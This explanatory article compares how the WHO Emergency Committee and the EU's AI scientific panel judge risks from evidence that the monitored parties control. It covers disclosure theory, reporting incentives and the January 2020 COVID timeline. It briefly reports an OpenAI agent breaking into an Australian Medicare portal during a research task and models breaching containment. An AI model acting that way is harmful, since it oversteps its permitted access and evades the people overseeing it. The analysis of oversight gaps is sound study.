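# How expert alert panels judge risks when the monitored parties hold the evidence

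## What is an expert alert panel, and where does its evidence come from?

An expert alert panel is a group of independent specialists whose tasks include warning a public authority of a danger. The panel does not itself take the measures that follow. Such panels are well established for epidemics and new for the most capable AI models. The monitored party is a state with an outbreak on its territory or a company with a model on the market. It usually holds much of the evidence, such as hospital records, laboratory results or logs of a model's behaviour, so the panel often has to judge a risk from what the monitored party has noticed and passed on.

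A regulator, unlike an alert panel, can compel and punish. Under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, the regulator for general-purpose AI models (models able to perform many different tasks) is the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. It can request technical documentation, run evaluations, demand corrective steps and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). An inspector examines the site, records or product directly, whereas an alert panel may never see any of them. A panel member can also act as an inspector. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) allows the Commission to appoint a member of its AI panel to evaluate a model on its behalf, but the Commission must first consider whether the job would affect that member's impartiality in ongoing panel work.

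General advisory committees have the slower job of advising on how a body of rules should work, and nobody expects them to raise an alarm. Alongside its AI panel, the EU has an Advisory Forum, whose members come from academia, civil society and industry and advise on matters such as technical standards (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). When the Forum met in November 2026, its members discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible topics for future advice (Uuk, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, 2026).

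### Two panels

The Emergency Committee of the World Health Organization (WHO) advises the organisation's Director-General under the International Health Regulations (IHR), a treaty that binds 196 countries (WHO, *International Health Regulations*). It mainly advises on whether an event is a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC), which is an extraordinary event that puts other states at risk through the international spread of disease and may require a coordinated international response. Under the treaty text in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), the Director-General convenes the committee, selects its members, supplies the agenda and the information, and makes the final determination, so the committee has little initiative. The affected state presents its views, and at least one member should be an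 expert whom that state has nominated. In January 2020, the members did not agree to recommend a PHEIC for the new coronavirus until they reconvened on the 30th, when more information was available (Villarreal, 2022).

The EU's scientific panel can act on its own initiative. The Commission appointed its 60 experts in June 2026 for two years. *Article 68* of the AI Act requires them to be independent of any provider (a company that develops a model or puts its name to one) and forbids them to take instructions from anyone. Their tasks include alerting the AI Office to systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. A formal warning is called a qualified alert. To issue one, according to the European Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel needs "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level, or that it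 meets the Act's conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. A majority of the members must support the alert, and the AI Office then decides how to respond.

### How evidence reaches a panel

Six routes can bring evidence to a panel, and they differ in who controls when it arrives and what it contains.

Publication is the easiest route to use, and the monitored party controls nearly all of it. A health ministry issuing a bulletin, or an AI developer issuing a system card (its own report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards), chooses the date and the level of detail. A law can set a minimum, but companies do not always meet it. The AI Act requires providers to publish a summary of the content used to train their models. In August 2026, the AI Office sent formal demands to more than 30 companies that had not published a detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European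 Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

For mandatory reports, the law sets the deadline and the required contents, and the monitored party supplies the information. Under the IHR, a state must notify WHO of any event that may constitute a PHEIC within 24 hours of assessing it, and must then keep supplying details such as laboratory results and the numbers of cases and deaths. Because the 24 hours start only after the assessment, a government that takes weeks to recognise an outbreak can notify WHO long after the first infection and still meet the deadline.

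A request made through an authority gives that authority some of this control. The authority chooses the question, and either it or the law sets the deadline, but the monitored party still writes the answer. WHO can ask a state to verify a report that came from elsewhere, and the state must then send a first reply within 24 hours, with whatever information is available. In the EU, the Commission can send a provider a formal request for information, which sets a deadline and warns of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, according to Mondaq.

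The EU panel cannot send such a request itself, but after a special meeting on 9 October 2026 it contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, two American AI developers, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about all instances in which their models had breached containment, that is, escaped the environment meant to confine them, and whether any of these had affected the EU. The answers come from the companies' own records, so they will not include incidents the companies have not noticed.

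Direct access means permission to test the model itself, or to inspect its internals or the developer's records, instead of reading reports about it. The examiners decide what to look for. The two systems differ in who can authorize this access. The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the provider's information proves insufficient. WHO, under the IHR's article on verification, can only offer to help with an on-site assessment, and the state may decline.

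Independent detection means finding evidence without the monitored party's cooperation. For disease, this evidence often comes from other countries. The IHR require them to inform WHO, as far as practicable within 24 hours, when imported or exported cases point to a health risk outside their own territory. Those who detect the danger decide when to share the evidence and how much to share, but they have only what is visible from outside. A sick traveller shows that a disease has spread but reveals little about how many patients are in hospital at the source. The monitored party is also still involved, because WHO must consult the state concerned and try to obtain verification from it before acting on reports from other sources.

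The last route is through insiders, such as a doctor or an employee who reports what they have seen. Insiders choose what to report and when, but they see only what their job allows, and fear of losing that job may well delay their decision. The Commission has opened a whistleblower tool and a complaints tool for alleged infringements of the AI Act, as well as a channel for companies that build on other firms' models, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. The IHR give informants weaker protection. WHO must make information from unofficial sources available to states, and may keep the source confidential only where this is "duly justified".

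On most of these routes, someone else sees the evidence before the panel does. The Director-General assembles the Emergency Committee's information, and the Commission runs the whistleblower tool. The EU panel may also include information it has gathered itself in an alert, and it may hold hearings with stakeholders if at least three members ask for them and the Chair agrees. The Commission must publish who took part in a hearing and what it concluded, so hearings are poorly suited to confidential warnings.

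### Three ways the evidence fails

The monitored party may know of a danger and not report it, may not know of it, or may report it in a form that nobody can check. One incident in Australia illustrates the first two cases.

On 19 June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Someone had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament. It shows that the company did not know about the breach for up to 54 days, until a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and that its security staff had documented the breach by 12 August.

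OpenAI documented the breach at least 29 days before it told the responsible agency, Services Australia. It may have spent some of that time confirming the finding. It emailed the agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised the delay, saying, "It took until September 10 before there was any notification at all" (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026).

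The reporting lag is the time between an event and when the authority learns of it, including any time before the monitored party itself notices. Here it was 83 days, plus the day and a half that the email went unread. Because of a delay within the government, the Prime Minister's office heard only nine days after the email.

The two delays need different remedies. A penalty for late reporting might have shortened the 29 days, but it would have done much less about the earlier 54, which depended on how closely OpenAI watched its agents. The Australian government could not tell the two periods apart because it heard nothing during either. Independent detection could have shortened both, but the government's own systems had not picked up the intrusion, and Albanese said the investigation would look into why.

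Reports that outsiders cannot verify are a different problem. If a developer declares how much computing power it used to train a model, or how the model scored on a test for dangerous abilities, an outside expert without access to the data centre or the model has little means of confirming either figure. In an open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the AI Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' self-declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them. The three organisations are campaigning for full enforcement of the Act, but the weakness they describe does not depend on any company having lied, because even a true figure is of little use to a panel if nobody can check it.

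### Misses and false alarms

A panel can make two kinds of error. One is a miss, where the danger is real but the panel raises no alert or raises it too late to be useful. The other is a false alarm, where the panel raises an alert and the danger turns out to be absent or far smaller than the panel feared.

The harm from a miss is the harm that a warning might have prevented. False alarms also do harm, and both sets of rules take this into account. The stated purpose of the IHR includes avoiding "unnecessary interference with international traffic and trade". The EU panel needs a majority for an alert because, as the European Commission explains in its implementing rules, an alert may have serious implications for a provider. The harm from a false alarm depends on what follows it. When the Director-General declares a PHEIC, he or she also issues temporary recommendations to states, which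 can cover travellers and goods. After a qualified alert, the AI Office has to assess the matter but may close it without further action, and the panel can correct or withdraw what it sent. On paper, the EU panel can therefore tolerate more false alarms than the Emergency Committee can, although a provider might still suffer if an unfounded alert became public.

A panel with no evidence of its own risks both missing real dangers and raising false alarms. In the extreme case, it sees only the monitored party's reports, and these read the same whether or not there is a danger. If the panel then raises an alert nine times out of ten, it misses only one real danger in ten but raises a false alarm in nine out of ten harmless cases. For any alert rate *q*, the miss rate is 1 − *q* and the false-alarm rate is *q*, so raising more alerts reduces one error only by increasing the other by the same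 amount. To reduce both, the panel needs evidence that differs depending on whether the danger is real. Actual reports are seldom this uninformative, but the more freely the monitored party can shape them, the closer the panel comes to the extreme case.

The monitored party also holds much of the evidence that would clear it. OpenAI said in a statement reported by Cyprus Mail that its review had found no evidence of access to patient records in the Medicare breach. An outside expert who knew in July only that an AI agent had broken into a Medicare server would have had good reason to warn of stolen patient data. On OpenAI's account, that warning would have been a false alarm. But an expert who relied on OpenAI to report the breach would have raised no alert before September.

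## Why would a monitored party report bad news, and what does its silence show?

A company that reports a breach risks fines and lost customers, and a state that reports an outbreak risks losing trade and tourists. Both may still report, because an audience that knows they hold evidence can treat their silence as bad news. Economists call this argument unravelling. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, worked it out for sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do.

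### The unravelling argument

Suppose that a regulator oversees five AI developers. Each has tested its model and knows the model's danger score. The scores run from 1 (safest) to 5 (most dangerous), with one model at each score. The regulator knows all this but not which model has which score. Developers can show their scores without effort or expense, and the regulator can verify any score it is shown. It restricts each model in proportion to the score it expects that model to have.

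If all five developers stay silent, the regulator expects a score of 3 from each. The developers with scores of 1 and 2 can get lighter restrictions by showing their results, so they do. The remaining scores are 3, 4 and 5, so the regulator now expects a 4 from each silent developer, and the developer with a 3 has a reason to disclose. The regulator then expects 4.5 from each of the last two, so the developer with a 4 discloses as well. The regulator can then work out that the last developer's model scored 5 without seeing the test.

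The regulator knows every score even though no law forced anyone to disclose. In Milgrom's version, buyers assume that any product information a salesman withholds is unfavourable. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, noted that under most earlier theories of disclosure, full disclosure is optimal when firms can make credible announcements.

A panel cannot treat silence about outbreaks or AI incidents as an admission. Unravelling starts with the party that has the best news, and it works only if that party can prove it. A developer can prove a good test score by letting someone repeat the test, but it has much more trouble proving that none of its agents has ever broken into an outside system. Similarly, a government can confirm an outbreak with laboratory samples, but no sample can confirm the absence of one. Healthy countries normally send WHO no notifications, so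 a country hiding an outbreak looks like most other countries.

### Why a party can afford to stay silent

Even when good news can be proved, the audience may not know whether the party has any evidence. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would move the share price if released but would not change the firm's future earnings. One explanation is that investors cannot tell a manager who is hiding a forecast from one who has none.

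A developer that has not tested its model cannot prove it, so a developer with a bad result can stay silent and pass for untested. Suppose that there are many developers, that scores from 1 to 5 are equally common, with 5 the worst, and that only half of the developers have tested their models. Out of every ten developers, five have no result to show, and their models average 3. Two more have scores of 4 or 5 and also stay silent. The regulator therefore expects a score of (5 × 3 + 2 × 4.5) / 7, or about 3.4, from a silent developer. This is better than a 4 or a 5, so the developers with those scores gain by staying silent. If nine in ten developers had tested their models, silence would look much more suspicious, and only those with a 5 would still gain from it.

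Disclosure can also harm the party that makes it. A detailed report may reveal trade secrets, and a report of a small outbreak may provoke trade barriers out of proportion to the danger. Suppose that all five developers have tested their models again, but each would lose the equivalent of 0.75 points by disclosing. The developer with a 4 would then lose 4.75 points in total if it disclosed, but only 4.5 if it stayed silent alongside the developer with a 5. The regulator correctly infers that both models are dangerous but cannot tell which is worse. Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith (2023), in *Disclosing to Informed Traders*, modelled both the cost of disclosure and doubt about whether the manager is informed, and found that the manager discloses only sufficiently favourable news.

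A party can also choose not to look for bad news. Matthews and Postlewaite's *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (1985) and Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994) treat information as something a seller chooses whether to acquire. A law that requires sellers to publish every test result can then backfire. If buyers trust that sellers obey it, they take silence to mean that there was no test, so a seller who fears a bad result can skip the test without raising suspicion. To prevent this, the law has to require testing as well as publication.

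Governments face the same choice about disease surveillance. In their working paper *Incentives for surveillance and reporting of infectious disease outbreaks*, Malani and Laxminarayan (2007) argued that trade sanctions can reduce surveillance as well as reporting. A country that does not look for outbreaks has none to report, so it can stay silent without breaking a promise to report them.

The example's last assumption is that the developers can hide a score but cannot choose how the test produces it. Kamenica and Gentzkow's *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) shows what happens when the interested party designs the test and then honestly reports every result. In the paper's example, a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, while a prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so a perfect investigation would lead to convictions in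 30% of cases.

The prosecutor can do better with a less precise investigation. He designs one that returns "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants and for 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows exactly how it works, so when she sees a "guilty" result, she calculates a 50% probability of guilt, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts 60 defendants, half of them wrongly, although nobody has lied to her or hidden anything. A developer could similarly choose a safety test that every safe model passes and many dangerous models pass too. Publishing all the results would not correct this, because the weakness is in the choice of test.

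### How much a panel can learn from silence

Since silence is neither an admission nor proof of safety, a panel has to estimate how much it should lower its concern. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the answer once the panel has three numbers. Let *p* be the chance of danger before the silence, *d* the share of real dangers that the party detects, and *r* the share of detected dangers that it reports. Suppose also that the party never reports a danger that does not exist. The chance of danger after silence is then

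*p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*).

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 cases are dangerous, so the chance of danger starts at 10%. If the monitored party detects 60% of the dangers and reports half of those, it reports 30 and stays silent about 70. It also stays silent in the 900 harmless cases. Of the 970 silent cases, 70 are therefore dangerous, so silence lowers the chance of danger only slightly, from 10% to 7.2%.

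| What the party does | Dangers reported, out of 100 | Chance of danger after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Detects 60%, reports half of them | 30 | 7.2% |
| Detects all, reports half of them | 50 | 5.3% |
| Detects 60%, reports all of them | 60 | 4.3% |
| Detects and reports 95% of all dangers | 95 | 0.55% |

Complete honesty lowers the chance of danger after silence from 7.2% to 4.3%, but no further while the party still misses 40% of dangers, because an honest party is silent about those too. To bring the chance below 1%, the party would have to detect and report about 91% of dangers, so even a perfectly honest party would need to detect at least that share. If the party detected every danger but reported only half of them, the chance would still be 5.3%.

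The panel will rarely know *d* and *r*, and the party has good reason to present both as high. Suppose the panel thinks the party is equally likely to report 95% of dangers or only 30%. The average is 62.5%, so silence lowers the chance of danger to 4.0%, compared with 0.55% if the panel could assume the 95% rate. An outside check on how well the party monitors itself can therefore help the panel even if the check finds no danger.

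A long silence does not always provide more reassurance than a short one. If a party has a 30% chance each quarter of detecting and reporting an existing danger, four silent quarters lower the probability of that danger from 10% to 2.6%, assuming each quarter's miss is independent of the others. But if the party's instruments cannot register this kind of danger, it will miss the danger every quarter, and the later silences add no reassurance. OpenAI did not learn of its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal for up to 54 days, and a panel that counted each quiet day in that period as separate evidence of safety would have been wrong.

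### What happens to countries that report outbreaks

Outbreaks provide most of the evidence on how monitored parties behave, because many governments have had to decide whether to report one over several decades. The losses they fear are real. When cholera broke out in Peru in 1991, WHO stated that the outbreak should on no account lead to travel restrictions. North American and European countries restricted Peruvian travellers anyway, according to the briefing note *Outbreak-Related Travel Restrictions*. Half of all foreign tourists cancelled their trips, which cost the tourism industry an estimated $150 million. Malani and Laxminarayan put Peru's losses at $790 million.

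WHO gave similar advice during the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, but 47 states imposed trade or travel barriers anyway. In *Domestic politics and the WHO's International Health Regulations* (2016), Worsnop argued that governments use such barriers to avoid losing political support at home. If so, a state that reports an outbreak cannot count on medical arguments to prevent them. In *Provoking Barriers* (2017), Worsnop described the result as a commitment problem. Other states would benefit from early reports, but they cannot credibly promise to avoid excessive measures after receiving one, so the state with the outbreak has reason to conceal it.

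A long reporting lag does not by itself prove concealment. On 11 February 2003, China's health ministry reported 300 cases and 5 deaths from SARS, a new respiratory disease, to WHO. According to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak Reporting* (2014), it later acknowledged that the outbreak dated back to 16 November 2002, 87 days before that report. Some of the delay may have been innocent, because doctors need time to recognise a new disease. But Malani and Laxminarayan write that health authorities in Guangdong had told the national ministry about a cluster of unusual pneumonia cases in November, so some officials had noticed the problem long before the ministry reported it to WHO.

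Worsnop's *Concealing Disease* (2019) used data on how quickly states reported outbreaks between 1996 and 2014 to try to separate inability to report from unwillingness. It found evidence that unwillingness, as well as inability, delays reporting. States with more exposure to trade and states with more domestic political opposition took longer to report, according to a passage of the study quoted in a student's blog post, BASIS Independent's *Economic Disincentives of Reporting* (2025). These are associations, and trade exposure may go together with other features of a country that slow its reports. The dataset also leaves out any outbreak that a government hid for good, so it cannot show how common successful concealment is.

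### Meningitis reporting in Africa

A study of meningitis comes closer to a test of cause and effect, because governments' incentive to report cases changed twice. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examined reports to WHO from 54 African countries. After an outbreak at the 1987 Hajj, the annual Muslim pilgrimage to Mecca, Saudi Arabia required pilgrims to be vaccinated from 1988, and its officials reportedly concentrated on travellers from countries where meningitis was common. The vaccine cost $55, too much for many pilgrims, so a government that reported cases risked making the pilgrimage harder for its own citizens. The incentive reversed in 1996 when, after another large outbreak, a WHO-led group began to supply subsidised vaccine to countries that could show that cases in a district had crossed an epidemic threshold.

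The researchers recorded whether each country reported any meningitis cases in a given year, then compared the yearly changes before 1988, between the two policies, and after 1996. During the Hajj period, the share of countries reporting fell by 5.0 percentage points a year relative to the earlier trend. After the vaccine programme began, it rose by 6.2 points a year. Measles reporting by the same countries, used as a comparison because neither policy concerned measles, showed no significant change. Relative to the measles trends, the fall in meningitis reporting was 3.4 points a year and only weakly significant, while the rise was 6.6 points and clearly significant. The evidence that help encourages reporting is therefore stronger than the evidence that the vaccination rule discouraged it.

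The countries that stopped reporting were mostly those whose silence was believable. Twenty-one of the 54 countries lie in the "meningitis belt", where epidemics recur, and before 1980 they had reported four and a half times as many cases on average as the others. After 1988 the number of reporting countries fell sharply outside the belt and much less inside it. The researchers suggest that Saudi officials would not have believed a country with a history of large outbreaks if it suddenly reported none. This pattern fits Dye's argument, because silence protects a party only if the audience finds it plausible that there is nothing to report.

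The study could observe only reports, so another possible explanation is that the Hajj rule led to more vaccination and some countries had no cases left to report. Laxminarayan and colleagues reply that vaccination should then have reduced reporting in the countries with the most cases too. That reply is not decisive, because a country with a handful of cases can reach zero much more easily than one with thousands. Their evidence that Saudi Arabia did not enforce the rule strictly and that many pilgrims entered unvaccinated is more persuasive.

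The timing of the policies is another difficulty, since both followed major outbreaks. The number of reporting countries peaked in 1987, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal. The 1996 programme also introduced a standard method of reporting, which could have increased reports without any change in incentives. Laxminarayan and colleagues point out that better procedures should have helped most inside the belt, but reports increased more outside it. They still caution that an observational study cannot prove causation.

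### Detection, publicity and the price of a report

Better surveillance may not make a government more likely to report an outbreak. *Incentives for Reporting Infectious Disease Outbreaks* (Malani and Laxminarayan, 2011) models a government that has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak. If it reports, it may receive medical help but is likely to face trade sanctions. In the model, other countries take a report more seriously when it comes from a reliable detection system, so they cut trade further. The paper is theoretical, so it shows that this effect is possible but doesn't measure its size.

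The model also shows that not all sanctions discourage reporting. Laxminarayan and Malani (2009), in *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, explain how sanctions could even speed it up. If other countries match their restrictions to the size of the outbreak when it is reported, a government that reports ten cases faces lighter restrictions than one that waits until there are a thousand. Early reporting matters because plans to contain a deadly influenza pandemic depend on recognising human-to-human transmission within about three weeks of the first case. But importing countries would again have difficulty committing to such a policy, because each decides on its own restrictions and a frightened public may demand a border closure after the first ten cases.

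A government gains little from hiding an outbreak that newspapers have already reported. Informal surveillance, such as news reports and online rumours, is an important channel for publicising outbreaks and is less likely to discourage disclosure, according to *Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks*. The 2014 study of reporting lags found shorter lags in countries with more internet access and a freer press. An earlier study, *Is the reporting timeliness gap for avian flu and H1N1 outbreaks in global health surveillance systems associated with country transparency?* (2013), found that the time gap between reports on ProMED-mail, an email network for disease alerts, and reports from WHO was associated with civil liberties and human development. Neither result shows that a free press causes faster reporting. The 2013 study used development data from a single year and could not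 account for communications infrastructure, which may also speed up reports.

Reporting also depends on capacity. *The barriers and enablers of outbreak reporting in the Asia-Pacific region* (2026), a mixed-methods study of field epidemiologists, found that shortages of staff, diagnostic equipment and time still seriously hinder reporting below the national level. Respondents also described political and bureaucratic barriers. A local doctor without a laboratory and a minister worried about exports can both delay the same report, and fixing one problem leaves the other in place.

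### Lighter penalties for those who report themselves

If the cost of reporting keeps parties silent, an authority can lower the fine for those that report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell argued for this in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a company that hides a breach has a 20% chance of being caught and fined €10 million. Hiding the breach costs it €2 million on average. If the authority fines a company that reports itself €1.9 million, reporting is cheaper. The authority learns of the breach without having to search for it, and the company still pays almost as much on average as before, so it has nearly the same reason to prevent breaches.

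Leniency can weaken deterrence if the discount is too large. If a safeguard that would have prevented the breach costs €1.5 million, a fine of €1.9 million for self-reporters still gives the company a financial reason to buy it. If the authority lowers the fine to €1 million, the company saves money by skipping the safeguard and reporting the breach when it happens, so the authority gets a prompt report of harm that the higher fine would have prevented.

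Setting the right discount is harder than the example suggests, because companies differ in how likely they think they are to be caught. A company that puts its chance at 5% expects to lose only €0.5 million by hiding a breach, so it will not report if the fine for doing so is €1.9 million. If the fine were low enough for it to report, the first company would abandon its safeguard. The authority can ease this conflict by getting better at finding breaches itself, so leniency works best when it has some independent means of detection. If companies believed that the chance of being caught was 50%, hiding a breach would cost them €5 million on average, and the authority could charge self-reporters nearly that much and still receive their reports.

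States usually face no fine that reporting could reduce. One Health Trust (2011), a research organisation, noted in a summary of work on reporting incentives that not reporting an outbreak carries no penalties. The main harm from reporting comes from other governments' barriers, which WHO cannot waive. WHO can, however, offer something in return for a report, as the meningitis programme did with vaccine, and such an offer does not depend on the restraint of dozens of frightened trading partners.

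A discount also does little to encourage reports of breaches that the company has not noticed. If the law punishes a company for hiding a known breach but not for failing to look, the company can avoid both the fine and the cost of monitoring by not looking. The discount makes this less attractive, but even a reduced fine is worse for the company than never finding out. An authority that wants those reports has to require companies to monitor their systems, and it has to check that they do.

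## What did WHO and its emergency committee know in January 2020?

On 30 December 2019, the health commission of Wuhan, China, warned local hospitals about an unexplained pneumonia. On 30 January 2020, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared the outbreak a PHEIC. Between those dates, WHO got most of what it knew about patients in Wuhan from Chinese officials, and its Emergency Committee relied on what WHO and the affected governments presented to it.

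### From the first notices to the genome

Some people in Wuhan had strong clues before the warning went out. By 27 December, a commercial laboratory had assembled most of the genome of a SARS-like coronavirus and shared its data with Wuhan officials, according to Kang (2021), in *China Confronts COVID-19*, a collection of Associated Press (AP) investigations. That day, a hospital reported unexplained pneumonia cases to a district disease control centre, according to *Fighting Covid-19* (2020), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office.

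WHO learned of the outbreak by three routes on 31 December 2019, according to the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response's *COVID-19* (2021). A Chinese business publication reported on one of the hospital notices, and the ProMED alert network posted a machine translation that WHO's system for scanning open sources picked up. Taiwan's disease control agency saw media reports and emailed WHO for more information. That afternoon Wuhan's health commission posted a bulletin about 27 cases, and WHO's office in China noticed it.

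China did not notify WHO directly by any of these routes. WHO's account has changed. In its first timeline, published in April, WHO (2020) wrote that Wuhan's commission "reported" the cluster on 31 December. In a fuller timeline published in June, WHO (2020) wrote that its China office had found the statement on the commission's website. China maintains in its white paper that it "promptly reported the situation".

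WHO asked China for information on 1 January and again the next day. On 3 January, Chinese officials first replied, describing 44 cases of pneumonia of unknown cause. The Independent Panel dates WHO's formal request for verification under the IHR to 3 January too, and by that date China met the 24-hour deadline for replying.

Several Chinese laboratories already knew the cause. Kang reports that the Wuhan Institute of Virology had decoded the genome of the new coronavirus by 2 January, the national disease control agency (China CDC) by 3 January and a third state laboratory by 5 January. But on 3 January the National Health Commission, China's top health authority, confidentially banned laboratories from publishing anything about the virus without permission. Its officials later said they wanted to keep the samples safe and have four laboratories confirm the result.

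On 5 January a Shanghai laboratory led by the virologist Zhang Yongzhen also finished sequencing the virus. It warned the commission that the virus was probably contagious through the respiratory tract and recommended precautions in public places. WHO alerted all its member states the same day and advised precautions against respiratory infections in general. But it said there was no evidence of significant transmission between people, relying on preliminary information from China.

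The world learned from *The Wall Street Journal* on 8 January that the cause was a new coronavirus. Chinese sources disagree about when WHO found out. A China CDC expert told the state broadcaster CGTN (2020) that China informed WHO immediately after isolating the virus on 7 January, but the white paper gives the date WHO was informed as 9 January. The newspaper report embarrassed WHO's staff, and one of them admitted internally that WHO was "already late" in announcing the virus.

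Zhang's team published the genome on 11 January without official permission. The state laboratories released their sequences the next day, and health authorities temporarily closed Zhang's laboratory. In the week after the three state laboratories had the full sequence, about 600 people caught the virus, roughly tripling the number of infections. Some scientists told the AP that the wait was reasonable because a mistaken identification would also have done harm. In 2003 some Chinese researchers had wrongly blamed chlamydia for SARS.

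The missing sequence also delayed detection abroad. On 8 January Thai airport officers stopped a sick traveller from Wuhan, and by the next day a Bangkok scientist had part of the genome of the traveller's virus. The scientist could not show that it was the Wuhan virus until Zhang published his sequence, which matched hers exactly.

### Recognising that the virus spread between people

China CDC's internal bulletins recorded no new cases from 5 January until 17 January, although hundreds of people were catching the virus. According to Kang, this was partly because confirming a case required a positive test, after which the hospital had to send the patient's samples to Beijing for full sequencing. Doctors also had reason to keep quiet. Wuhan police had reprimanded several of them for spreading news of the outbreak, and state television called them "rumormongers", according to PBS's *A Timeline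 of China's Response in the First Days of COVID-19*. The Chinese government denies that this was suppression and says it only urged one of the doctors, Li Wenliang, not to spread unconfirmed information.

Two teams of experts from Beijing investigated in Wuhan in early January and reported no clear signs of human-to-human transmission. They looked for severe pneumonia among people who had visited the Huanan seafood market, the suspected source, so their search was bound to miss most people who had caught the virus from another patient. More than half a dozen doctors and nurses fell ill around the time of the second team's visit.

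Some China CDC researchers concluded from the flat case count that the virus did not spread easily between people. But hardly any new patients could be counted, so the count would have stayed flat even if the virus did spread easily. On 12 January, a team in the southern city of Shenzhen with its own test kits found that six members of one family had the virus. Its leader said he told disease control offices at every level, but Shenzhen did not record its first confirmed case until 19 January.

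On 13 January Thailand announced the first case outside China. The next day Ma Xiaowei, head of China's National Health Commission, told provincial officials in a confidential teleconference that the outbreak was the most severe challenge since SARS and was likely to become a major public health event. His remarks come from a memo that an anonymous source gave the AP and two other people confirmed. WHO officials said the same day that limited human-to-human transmission was "certainly possible", but WHO then tweeted that the Chinese authorities had found "no clear evidence" of it.

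Ma's memo went little further than WHO's briefing on transmission itself, calling human-to-human spread "possible". The larger difference was in how officials acted. The memo told every locality to prepare for a pandemic, and the commission sent out 63 pages of instructions marked "not to be publicly disclosed". On 15 January China CDC internally began its highest level of emergency response, while the head of its emergency centre told state television that the risk of sustained human-to-human transmission was low. The white paper describes the 14 January teleconference in milder terms, saying the commission cautioned that there was great uncertainty and that further spread could not be ruled out.

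After officials made it easier to confirm a case and began a nationwide search, Wuhan's count rose by 4 on 17 January, by 17 on 18 January and by 136 on 19 January. WHO received a more complete list of cases on 16 January, and its regional office reported evidence of limited human-to-human transmission on 19 January. On 20 January Zhong Nanshan, who led a new expert team sent to Wuhan, confirmed on national television that the virus was spreading between people.

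WHO's first mission to Wuhan visited on 20 and 21 January. Chinese officials told its members that more than a dozen doctors and nurses had been infected, but the mission did not get "transmission trees", which would have shown who had infected whom. On 22 January the mission said that the evidence suggested human-to-human transmission and that its full extent needed more investigation.

The table shows when someone in China had each important piece of information and when it became public. The dates come from Kang, the white paper and WHO's timeline.

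| Information | Known in China by | Public on | Days between | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan | 27 December | 30 December | 3 | Leaked hospital notices |
| New coronavirus as the cause | 2 January | 8 January | 6 | Foreign newspaper |
| Full genome | 2 January | 11 January | 9 | Unauthorised publication by a laboratory |
| First death | 9 January | 11 January | 2 | Chinese media |
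| Likelihood of a major public health event | 14 January | 20 January | 6 | Official announcements |

### Public praise and private complaints

WHO often had little more information than the public did. "They're giving it to us 15 minutes before it appears on CCTV," Chinese state television, Gauden Galea, WHO's representative in China, said at an internal meeting. The Associated Press' *China delayed releasing coronavirus info, frustrating WHO* (2020) quotes the remark from a recording. WHO was publicly thanking China for sharing the genome "immediately" and calling its commitment to transparency "very impressive, and beyond words".

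WHO officials began complaining about a lack of information in the week of 6 January. Maria Van Kerkhove, an epidemiologist at WHO, said it had "very minimal information", too little for proper planning. Michael Ryan, who led its emergencies programme, said it lacked a laboratory diagnosis, the patients' ages and locations, and a chart of cases over time. Galea said WHO had asked formally and informally for more epidemiological information, but "when asked for specifics, we could get nothing".

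WHO staff discussed how to press China without losing access or getting Chinese scientists into trouble. In the second week of January, Ryan said it was time to "shift gears" and apply more pressure. He noted that WHO had publicly rebuked Tanzania in September 2019 for withholding details about a suspected Ebola outbreak, and said it had to be consistent. WHO did not rebuke China, but it refused to let China approve information before WHO shared it with other countries. Galea said such approval would be incompatible with WHO's responsibilities.

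The AP concluded that WHO praised China to coax more information out of it. The recordings are good evidence of what officials said to each other, but they do not prove why WHO praised China. Some of the praise was sincere, since WHO's experts admired how quickly Chinese scientists had identified the virus. The AP also chose which passages to publish. It would not give WHO the audio or transcripts because it wanted to protect its sources, and WHO's officials would not answer questions without them.

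WHO's praise of China, whatever its purpose, could have misled other governments. A government that believed China was sharing everything would have taken the flat case count of early January as good news. WHO's staff knew they were not getting the details, but health ministries that read only WHO's public statements did not know this.

### The committee divides, then agrees

The Emergency Committee met by teleconference on 22 January. Its chair, Didier Houssin, described the members as split "50/50", according to ContagionLive's *Wuhan Coronavirus Outbreak PHEIC Decision Delayed*. Tedros asked them to continue the next day, after China had announced it would close Wuhan's transport links.

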